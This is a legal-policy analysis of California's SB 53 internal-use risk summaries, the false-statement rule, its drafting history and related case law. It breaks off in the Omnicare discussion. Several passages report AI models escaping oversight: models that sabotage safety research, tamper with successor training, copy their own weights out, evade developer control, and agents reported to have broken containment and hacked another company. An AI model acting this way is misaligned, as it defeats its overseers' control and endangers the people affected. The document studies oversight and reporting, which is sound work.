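# Internal-use risk summaries under California's SB 53 as a check on insider allegations

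## What large AI developers must tell California about internal use

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a California statute on the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its reporting rules concern documents that AI companies must publish, but one subdivision requires the largest developers to regularly send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These internal-use summaries give the state a dated record of each company's account of that risk, which it can compare with any different account a staff member later gives.

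### Why use inside a company matters

AI companies use their newest models before anyone else can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would first run inside the companies developing them, and found that governance of this stage appeared to be absent. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from February 24, 2026. It announced the model six weeks later, on April 7, and released it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. The interval is probably shorter for more recent models, though outsiders often do not know it.

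A model used inside the company can also do more than the same model sold to customers, who reach it through metered and logged interfaces. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that an internal model may read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, and that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. According to Delaney and colleagues, a misbehaving model could corrupt safety research, tamper with the training of its successor, or copy its own weights (its numerical parameters) out of the company. They also warn that a malicious employee could do much the same with the model's help.

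Outsiders can learn about a released model from user complaints, press coverage and independent research, but internal use produces no such signals. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. A regulator learns about an AI company's internal use only from the company or someone who works there.

### "Trust but verify", and who is covered

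SB 53 grew out of a report that Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. That report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their systems and that information is tested through mechanisms including third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced its link to the report in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi, et al., 2026), a later guide to putting the law into practice, describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies have the power to check.

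An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish risk assessments of the models they used internally. Before the bill passed, amendments replaced these public assessments with confidential summaries to Cal OES, according to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis.

The duty falls only on a "large frontier developer", as defined in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. The developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

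The revenue test fits poorly with the purpose of the summaries, because a laboratory that kept a very capable model to itself and sold little would owe the state no summary unless an affiliate's revenue brought it over the threshold. California also keeps no register of covered developers. Kwon and Casper note that New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, requires large developers to identify themselves to the state, whereas California has to work out who should be filing.

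### The reporting duty

Section 22757.12(d) of the Business and Professions Code sets out the duty in a single sentence. A large frontier developer that has made "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own use of its frontier models must send Cal OES a summary. Summaries are due "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates to Cal OES in writing, "with written updates, as appropriate".

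Three months is only the default interval for these summaries, though commentators usually call them quarterly. A developer may choose a different interval without Cal OES's approval, as long as the schedule is "reasonable," which the statute does not define. A quarter without a filing therefore does not by itself show a breach, because the company may have chosen a different schedule. It is also unclear whether the statute's "written updates" are updates to the schedule or to the summaries.

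The words "any assessment" cover unfavorable assessments as well as reassuring ones. But the provision requires only a summary of assessments that exist, and does not require the developer to carry one out. Any obligation to do so comes from the company's frontier AI framework, a public document that must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The company must then comply with that framework. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper observe that the law does not define "extensively". Delaney and colleagues add that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A company that has promised few assessments, or only cursory ones, may therefore have very little to summarize.

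SB 53 doesn't define "internal use" either. Its closest definition is of "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Internal use would then most naturally mean the developer's own use of a model for any purpose, such as research, coding or testing, whether or not the public can use it too. Researchers disagree on the definition. Kwon and Casper count only systems available exclusively inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) goes by the task instead, and includes publicly available models if they do sensitive work such as generating training data. The choice of definition could determine whether a summary covers a commercial model that also writes the company's training code. The statutory phrase, "internal use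 of its frontier models", has no exception for models already on sale.

A summary can also be out of date. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools through February. By March it may be a substantially different system, even though the company regarded each change as minor. An accurate summary of the January assessment could therefore describe a system that no longer exists.

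### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The summaries need only cover assessments of "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow meaning in SB 53. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

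- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broader class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

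Much of what worries people inside AI companies could fall outside this definition of catastrophic risk. A model that quietly spoils months of safety research does real damage, as does a run of small security failures, but it may be hard to trace any later disaster back to either as a single incident. Unless a company treated such problems as part of a catastrophic risk assessment, it can leave them out of its summary and still cover every such assessment.

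### How the summary differs from the other documents

SB 53 creates three other kinds of document, and for each of them the Legislature listed what must go in.

| Document | Who owes it | When | Required contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The developer's approach to ten topics, including internal use | The public, apart from redactions |
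| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Seven basic items; large developers add summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework | The public, apart from redactions |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; an appropriate authority must hear within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Cal OES, and officials to whom the state passes it |
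| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | None listed | Cal OES personnel with a specific need to know |

A model that never leaves the company triggers no transparency report. The threshold for incident reports is also high. All but one of the qualifying events involve actual harm. The exception is a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold when they broke containment and hacked the company Hugging Face. For a model that stays in-house and has not yet hurt anyone, the summary may be the only account of its risks the state receives.

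The state also has lighter duties for the summaries than for incident reports. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers submit, but the statute does not require it to review the summaries. From 2027 Cal OES must publish an annual report of anonymized information about incidents, which need not mention the summaries. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and other agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. That omission could matter because Cal OES holds the summaries, while only the Attorney General can sue over a false one. The Attorney General's lawyers would seem to have a need to know, but the Legislature did not specify how a summary would reach them.

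### The portal and the filings so far

Developers file the summaries through a secure portal linked from the Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The same portal takes incident reports from developers and members of the public. The page repeats the Legislature's finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, but for the summaries it only quotes the statutory sentence in full, without a template, list of questions or guidance on content.

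Delaney and colleagues conclude that developers have significant discretion over what goes into their reports on internal use, and Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosures such as the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. Such a figure is a checkable claim, meaning one that a document, log or witness could show to be true or false. Section 22757.12(d) does not require companies to include one.

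As of early December 2026, there is no public count of the summaries, no list of the companies that have filed them or the schedules they chose, and no published text. People can ordinarily request state documents under the California Public Records Act, but section 22757.13(f) exempts reports of internal-use assessments. The Legislature's stated reason was that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption covers the reports themselves and does not plainly stop Cal OES from announcing how many it has received.

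Nobody outside the state government can check a summary against other evidence, and the state has little to check it with. Kwon and Casper note that Cal OES receives summaries without the underlying evaluation data, and that the law provides no independent verification. The campaign group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), argued that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for mandatory standards and independent oversight. Until such measures become law, evidence about internal use that contradicts a summary is most likely to come from an insider.

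Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer tells the Attorney General that monitoring of the company's internal AI agents was off for three weeks in March, but the company's April summary to Cal OES said monitoring was on throughout the quarter. The engineer's report might give the state a false-statement case, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, subject to a good-faith exception. If the company had written only that it maintains appropriate safeguards, the engineer could be right about March without contradicting the summary. The summaries' usefulness for checking such allegations therefore depends partly on how often they are that vague.

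## When a false summary would break the law: the statute and its drafting record

Even if the engineer can prove that monitoring was off for three weeks in March, the state must still show that the company broke a rule when it filed its April summary. The closest fit is section 22757.12(e) of the Business and Professions Code, which directly follows the subdivision that requires the summaries. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such a statement about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frontier AI frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

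The California Legislature's rule does not mention intent, and it does not require that anyone relied on the statement or was harmed by it. Those elements make fraud hard to prove. To collect a penalty, however, the state would have to show that the company is a large frontier developer. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, named OpenAI as the only publicly known one as of January 26, 2026. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they used in training, so the state might need internal records to prove that another company qualifies. A company that had already sent Cal OES a summary would find it awkward to deny that the duty applied to it.

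### Whether a confidential filing is a "statement"

SB 53 does not define "statement". A company accused of misleading Cal OES could argue that the rule covers only what it tells the public, since most of the Act is about publication. LawAI at one point paraphrases the rule as a ban on "publishing" false statements. The penalty section, 22757.15, lists failing to transmit a compliant document separately from making a false statement, which might suggest that the Legislature meant to penalize bad filings only under the first category. The company could also cite the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, which describes protection for employees who expose falsehoods in frameworks and transparency reports but does not mention falsehoods in the summaries.

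The committee's wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost the same sentence appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for a July 16 hearing, before the bill contained any confidential summaries. The separate penalties do not prove much either, because one document can break both rules. For example, a transparency report could both omit a required item and contain a false sentence.

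The case for applying the false-statement rule to the summaries rests mainly on the statute's verbs. Developers "publish" frameworks and transparency reports, "transmit" summaries, and "make" statements. The next subdivision, on redactions, applies only when a developer "publishes documents", so the drafters could have limited the false-statement rule to public documents in the same way but did not. The Legislature also found that reporting was necessary to give accurate information to "the government and the public". The law firm ZwillGen lists the reports to Cal OES and the ban on false statements together under "Reporting & Accuracy Requirements", though that shows only how one firm organized its summary.

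The drafting history also suggests that the false-statement rule covers confidential reports. Under the July version of the bill, companies would have published their internal-use assessments, and the rule would clearly have applied to them. The September amendments made the reports confidential and added the good-faith exception to the rule, but did not limit the rule to public statements.

The argument that a filing is a statement seems stronger. Otherwise a company could lawfully tell the state's emergency agency something it could not lawfully post on its website. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes. But the Legislature did not expressly settle the point, and a defendant would have a respectable argument.

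### What the statement must be about, and how wrong it must be

A summary of a catastrophic risk assessment will mostly concern catastrophic risk or its management, but an insider may contradict a sentence whose link to catastrophe is disputable. In the monitoring example, the company could reply that its agents were never capable of causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so monitoring them was not part of managing catastrophic risk. The ban on false statements about the framework makes this reply less useful. If the company commits in its framework to monitoring its internal agents and reports in its summary that it did so, the state can argue that the company misdescribed its own compliance, without first having to prove how dangerous the agents were.

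The Legislature did not define "materially", though courts have worked out tests for materiality under other laws. A three-week gap in monitoring agents that can edit training code would probably be material, and a 20-minute outage probably would not. The word "misleading" extends the rule to some literally true statements, such as a company's claim that it had a monitoring system in place throughout the quarter when the system was installed but switched off.

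Omissions are harder to attack because the rule covers only statements. A company that wrote nothing about monitoring could break the rule only if the omission made the rest of its summary misleading.

The insider's evidence must also concern the same systems and period as the company's statement. An engineer's evidence that monitoring failed on one research cluster does not contradict a statement about the agents that review code, and a failure in May does not show that a description of March was false.

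SB 53 also does not clearly require a company to correct a summary that turns out to be wrong, since the "written updates" it mentions may concern only the filing schedule. But if the company discovered the March gap in June and repeated the old claim in its July summary, it would be making a new statement, knowing about the gap.

### The good-faith exception

A company can use the exception only if its statement was both reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who sincerely believed that monitoring was on, but signed the summary without asking the team that ran it, might fail the reasonableness requirement. A company that knew a claim was false would lack good faith, even if an outsider would have found the claim plausible.

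The exception protects statements of judgment much more than statements of fact. If a company writes that it considers the risk from internal use low, it can usually support that with some expert reasoning, and an insider who thinks the risk is high has shown only that experts disagree. But a claim that monitoring ran from January through March can be checked against records, and a company that got this wrong would have to explain why it was reasonable not to check the logs.

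The Legislature left open two questions that could decide a case. The first is whose good faith counts when the engineers knew about the outage but the policy staff who drafted the summary did not. The second is who has the burden of proof. The Attorney General would presumably treat the exception as a defense the company must establish, while the company could argue that the state must show that the rule applies.

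An insider can help the state most here by proving what the company knew when it filed. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees (those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents) can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except those the report accuses. If the engineer used this channel in March, a dated record would show that the company had the information before it filed in April. The company could more easily plead ignorance if the engineer went only to the Attorney General.

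Using the channel carries risk. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, particularly if few people have access to the channel, and that SB 53 does not expressly bar them from trying. It also notes that covered employees may use the channel on a good-faith belief, but the new law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a violation or a serious danger.

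### Other routes to a penalty

The good-faith exception applies only to the false-statement rule. Section 22757.15 also penalizes a large frontier developer that fails to transmit a compliant document or comply with its own framework, even if it acted in good faith.

The duty to transmit a compliant document matters most when a company leaves something out. If a safety team wrote two assessments in the first quarter, one reassuring and one alarming, and the company summarized only the reassuring one, every sentence in the summary might be true. But the duty covers "any assessment", so an insider who gave the state the second assessment would also give it a fairly direct case that the filing was incomplete. The state would not need to show that the omission misled anyone.

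This route works less well against vagueness. Because the Legislature set no minimum content for the summaries, nobody can point to a missing item. The Attorney General could argue that a single sentence saying that the company did an assessment is not a "summary" in any ordinary sense. The company might respond by pointing to the rules for transparency reports, which require large developers to summarize both their assessments and "the results of those assessments". Because the Legislature mentioned results there but not for the internal-use summaries, the company could claim that it need not give them. This seems a poor reading, because a summary without the conclusion leaves out the main point, but nothing in the text rules it out.

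Failure to follow the framework is a violation in its own right. If the company had promised continuous monitoring in its framework, the gap in March would violate the law whatever the company told Cal OES in April. The state could therefore sue on the basis of some insider reports without relying on the summary, but only if the framework contains a promise definite enough to break.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The Legislature did not specify whether a summary with five false sentences is one violation or five. It also set no penalty for false statements by frontier developers below the revenue threshold, although the rule binds them too. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws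 intact, including those under the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

### If nobody made an assessment

The engineer might instead report that the company put a new group of agents to work without assessing them. The company would then have nothing to summarize. The Legislature did not require companies to file a confirmation when they have nothing to report (a "nil return"), so Cal OES cannot readily tell a company that made no assessment from one that is withholding a summary.

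The word "any" makes the duty broader than it first appears. In a transparency report, a company need only summarize assessments it conducted under its framework. The duty to Cal OES has no such limit, so it could cover a memo that a safety researcher wrote unasked, or an outside evaluator's review. Section 22757.13(b), which provides for the filing portal, refers to assessments of the "potential for" catastrophic risk. That makes it harder for a company to exclude a memo on the ground that its author found the risk small. An insider who wrote such a memo could ask the state to check whether the company had reported it.

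The Legislature did not define "assessment". The July version of the bill covered assessments of "dangerous capabilities" as well as catastrophic risk, but the final law mentions only catastrophic risk. A company could therefore classify a test of whether a model can evade monitoring as a capability evaluation and leave it out of the summary. The state could reply that the definition of catastrophic risk includes evading a developer's control, but the dispute would then be about how to classify the test.

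The framework duty partly fills this gap. Section 22757.12(a)(10) requires the framework to describe internal-use risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Paragraph (a)(4) requires a company to describe a process for reviewing its assessments, which seems hard to do if it never made any. The Attorney General could argue that a framework with no assessment process for internal use does not comply with the Act.

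The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. "Whether" implies that a company could satisfy the law by disclosing that it does not assess some of them. The July version would have required companies to describe "in specific detail" the testing procedures they would apply to internal use. The final version omits both the testing procedures and the requirement of specific detail.

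The framework closes this gap only as far as the company has made commitments in it. If the company promised to assess every model before extensive internal use, the engineer's report is evidence that it broke that promise, and any claim that it complied with the framework would be false. The report is much weaker evidence if the company promised only to assess models "as appropriate".

### What the company has to keep

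A false-statement case needs records to compare with the summary, but SB 53 does not require the company to keep them. The Act's five-year retention duty covers only information that a developer redacts from a document it publishes. Companies send the summaries confidentially rather than publishing them, so the duty does not cover the assessment behind a summary or the logs behind that assessment.

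An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required companies to keep unredacted copies of their internal-use reports for five years, according to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Once the bill no longer made the reports public, the redaction rules stopped applying to them, and the Legislature did not write a separate retention rule.

A company may still have reasons to keep these records, such as a commitment in its framework or an expected lawsuit. It might also have redacted the same material from a published document, in which case the five-year duty would apply. Otherwise, an ordinary deletion policy could remove the evidence within months. An engineer who remembers that monitoring was off but has no document to support that account would be in a much weaker position when the state began to investigate.

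### Who can put the insider's report beside the summary

Cal OES receives the summaries, but SB 53 steers insiders toward the Attorney General. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code protects covered employees who take information to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not name Cal OES. The information must point to a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or to a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

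It is unclear who counts as a "covered employee." LawAI thinks the term could include anyone with information-security duties, or only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, is broader in that it protects all employees and covers reports to any government agency, which would include Cal OES. But it applies only if the employee reasonably believes that the information discloses a violation of law, not just a danger.

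The false-statement rule therefore has a second use for employees outside the covered group, because it turns some safety concerns into reports of a legal violation. Because the summaries are secret, though, few people inside a company are likely to see what it sends to Cal OES, and an engineer who has never read the April summary can hardly have reasonable cause to believe it is false. The engineer could still report a suspected breach of the public framework or a false public statement by the company. A covered employee could report the danger itself if it met the high threshold for catastrophic risk.

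Employees can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the office must keep the caller's identity and information confidential during its initial review, and must refer calls to the appropriate government authority. The analysis describes no guarantee of confidentiality after that review. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the statute for lacking compensatory and punitive damages for retaliation and expects lawsuits over what relief is available, whereas LawAI expects that a whistleblower who sued could win damages. LawAI puts the government fine for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation.

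Once the Attorney General has the engineer's report, someone has to connect it to the summary. Cal OES has no duty to review the summaries, so it is unlikely to flag a false one. The cost estimates in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis, assume that Cal OES will "receive" the summaries but "review" the incident reports. The Legislature did not tell the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the Cal OES unit to which the portal belongs, to look for false statements. The center coordinates information sharing on cybersecurity, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

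Cal OES could give the Attorney General a copy. The statute limits access to people with a need to know, but it doesn't require them to be Cal OES staff, so a state lawyer investigating a summary could qualify. Section 22757.13(e) covers sending reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. A company might object that the Legislature deliberately left the summaries out of that clause, but the clause treats the Attorney General as one of the senders. The Attorney General also could hardly enforce the duty to transmit a compliant summary without being able to read what a company transmitted.

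Cal OES staff could also compare a covered employee's report with the summary and tell the Attorney General whether the two conflict. Section 22757.13(e) lets the Attorney General send such reports to "appropriate state agencies", and Cal OES is an obvious candidate. Before sending a report, the Attorney General must weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The employee's confidentiality is not on that list, though it does appear in the rules for the Attorney General's annual public report on such disclosures, which begins in 2027.

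If Cal OES refused to share a summary, the Attorney General could demand it from the company. Government Code sections 11180 and following allow the head of a state department to subpoena documents when investigating matters within the department's jurisdiction, and the Attorney General heads the Department of Justice. The subpoena could also cover the assessment, drafts, internal messages and monitoring logs, which Cal OES probably does not have. The company could contest the subpoena in court, and it could not produce records it had already deleted.

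The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported that the Department of Justice expected to need eight positions for this work, at about $2 million a year, and could not absorb the cost without new funding. That estimate seems to date from the earlier plan, because it includes reviewing incident reports, which later became Cal OES's job. The later estimate, in the Assembly floor analysis, was at least in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if the department hired enforcement staff.

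### How the bill changed in 2025

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on May 28, 2025, when it mainly covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Amendments on July 8 added the reporting duties. The version that the Assembly privacy committee considered on July 16, with its proposed amendments, was in most respects tougher than the final law. The main cuts came in amendments dated September 5, and the Assembly passed the bill on September 12.

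| Provision | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use | The company publishes its assessments, on a schedule stated in days | The company sends confidential summaries to Cal OES, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| False statements | Prohibited | Prohibited, with a good-faith exception |
| Maximum penalty | From $10,000 to $10 million, depending on knowledge, danger and repetition | $1 million per violation |
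| Incident reports | Go to the Attorney General | Go to Cal OES |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

These changes split the documents between two offices. Under the July version, the Attorney General would have received the incident reports and the whistleblowers' reports, and could have read the internal-use assessments on the companies' websites. In September the Legislature sent the incident reports and the new summaries to Cal OES, but left enforcement with the Attorney General. The Senate floor analysis still quotes the bill's author describing incident reports to the Attorney General, so courts should be cautious about reading much into a stray phrase in the official analyses.

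According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Legislature narrowed the bill to address the opposition's concerns. The committee did not give a separate reason for each change, but many of the changes match objections in the record. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

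The committee had supported publishing the internal-use assessments because the most serious risks might appear well before a company released a model, and publication would help experts and the public prepare. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that detailed disclosures would help attackers, much as a bank would help robbers by posting the positions of its security cameras. The change to confidential summaries did not fully satisfy the coalition, which in September still considered quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from Cal OES. Anthropic, which supported the bill, listed the confidential summaries among the requirements that would formalize what many frontier companies already did.

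In July, the coalition asked that the rule on false statements apply only to a company that misled "intentionally", or at least "intentionally or recklessly". The Legislature did not adopt either standard. Under the good-faith exception, a company can still be liable for a careless statement. This matters for an insider's report because evidence that the company failed to check its own logs may be enough to establish liability.

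The final law lowered the maximum penalty for the most serious violations but raised it for the kind of false summary an insider is most likely to expose, one that creates no material risk of catastrophic harm. The earlier $10 million maximum would have applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A company that knowingly filed a false report without creating such a risk would have faced at most $100,000. If it had done so unknowingly, the maximum would have been $10,000, and on a first occasion it could have avoided the penalty by correcting the violation within 30 days. The final law allows up to $1 million in each of these cases. The business coalition objected, calling $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The Legislature did not include a correction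 period.

In July the coalition argued that calling contractors "employees" could cause confusion about their legal status, and proposed protecting both groups under a new category, "covered person." The Legislature instead removed contractors altogether. The committee noted in its September analysis that this left outside auditors and red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave, without whistleblower protection. These auditors and testers may know a good deal about whether a company's account of its internal testing is accurate. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also criticized the late amendments for narrowing who qualified for protection.

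The audits would have addressed vagueness by requiring the auditor to identify any part of a company's safety protocol, as the bill then called the framework, that was too unclear to judge compliance. The auditor would also have had access to the materials the company produced to comply with the Act, and would have reported on whether the company had followed its protocol. The committee had compared self-assessment without independent oversight to letting students grade their own exams, but it acknowledged that the AI auditing industry was still immature and proposed the 2030 start date for that reason. Without the audits, a company's vague wording may go unchallenged until the Attorney General asks a court to decide whether it was misleading.

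## How courts treat vague, hedged and incomplete statements

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted SB 53's false-statement rule. In February, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law (Fortune, 2026). In November, advocacy groups sued five AI companies to stop them from developing new models (Swenson, 2026). Neither dispute has yet produced a ruling on the rule.

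Until a court interprets SB 53, lawyers have to argue from decisions about other laws, mainly federal statutes on securities, bank loans, perjury and Medicaid billing. A California court interpreting a state statute would not have to follow these decisions, though it might borrow their reasoning where the wording is similar.

### True statements that mislead

In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a federal law against making "any false statement" to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a bank in 2011, then another $109,000 in two later loans. After the bank failed, he disputed an invoice for about $269,000, which included interest, and told the company collecting the debt that he had borrowed $110,000. He had borrowed that amount in the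 first loan, but his statement left out the two later loans. A jury convicted him under the law. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether his words were false in context.

The justices relied heavily on the many other statutes that ban "false or misleading" statements. If "false" already included "misleading", the second word would be redundant in all of them. SB 53 also uses both words. Suppose a company wrote that its staff reviewed its internal agents' logs in January but omitted that the reviews stopped in February. Under a ban on false statements alone, the company could make Thompson's argument. Under SB 53, the state could concede that the sentence was true and still argue that it gave the wrong impression of the quarter.

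Even under a ban on false statements, whether a statement is false depends partly on context. Justice Alito, in a separate opinion in *Thompson*, imagined a mother who finds an empty plate and asks her daughter whether she ate all the cookies. The girl, who ate 12, answers, "I ate three." Her statement is literally true but false as an answer to her mother's question.

A question can make an evasive answer easier to attack, but in *Bronston v. United States* (1973), its best-known case on literal truth, the Supreme Court sided with a witness who had given one. Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. A lawyer asked him under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. He did not mention his own former account in Geneva. The Court threw out his perjury conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should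 have noticed that the answer did not fit the question and asked again.

*Bronston* would probably not help an AI company much, because it concerned a criminal law that did not cover misleading answers. Its reasoning also depends on someone being able to ask a follow-up question. Cal OES receives a written summary and has published no questions for companies to answer. If it asked, "Was monitoring off at any time this quarter?", a reply that the company "maintains a monitoring program" would look evasive, but the same sentence looks only general in a summary that doesn't respond to a specific question.

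### Silence and half-truths

A summary can also leave a subject out. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of about 3 percent. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit of 0.5 percent for shipping fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell 41 percent. An investor sued, arguing that securities regulations required Macquarie to disclose the threat and that its silence was therefore misleading.

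The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The antifraud rule in the case covers half-truths, meaning accurate statements that leave out critical qualifying information, but not "pure omissions", where the company says nothing on the subject. Silence is not misleading under the rule simply because the company had a legal duty to disclose.

SB 53's false-statement rule also applies only to statements, so a court would probably make the same distinction. If monitoring was off for half the quarter, a summary that said "we monitor our internal agents" without disclosing the gap would be a half-truth, but a summary that never mentioned monitoring would not. A cautious company therefore has a reason to write less.

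In *Macquarie*, the justices noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission could still enforce its disclosure rules directly, even if investors could not do so through the antifraud rule. California's Attorney General could similarly get around the problem by seeking SB 53's separate penalty for failing to transmit a compliant summary, though this would help less if the company left out a fact that no assessment recorded.

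The other way around this rule relies on the Court's definition of a pure omission, which applies only when the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. If a company had listed every monitoring outage in its January, April and July summaries, an October summary that listed none would suggest that there had been none. So would a blank field for outages on a form. It is uncertain how far this argument extends because, as an article in the National Law Review noted, the Court did not decide what counts as a "statement made" or explain when an omission makes a statement misleading.

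*Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) shows that even billing codes submitted to the government can be half-truths. A teenager in Massachusetts died after treatment at a mental health clinic where many of the staff lacked the required licenses or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program, using codes for particular types of counseling and professional. The Supreme Court held that these codes were misleading because anyone reading them would have assumed that the staff had the basic qualifications for the job.

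A technical term in an internal-use summary could mislead in the same way. If a company reported that it had "red-teamed" an internal model, an official would probably assume somebody had seriously tried to make it misbehave. An insider who could show that the red-teaming was one employee typing a few prompts would have a plausible half-truth case, even though the company never gave details.

### Opinions and the facts behind them

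Much of a risk summary is likely to be opinion. The leading case on misleading opinions is *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), also from the U.S. Supreme Court. Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing homes. In the documents for a public share offering, it wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, under a law that makes companies liable for untrue or misleading statements in offering documents even if they did not intend to deceive.

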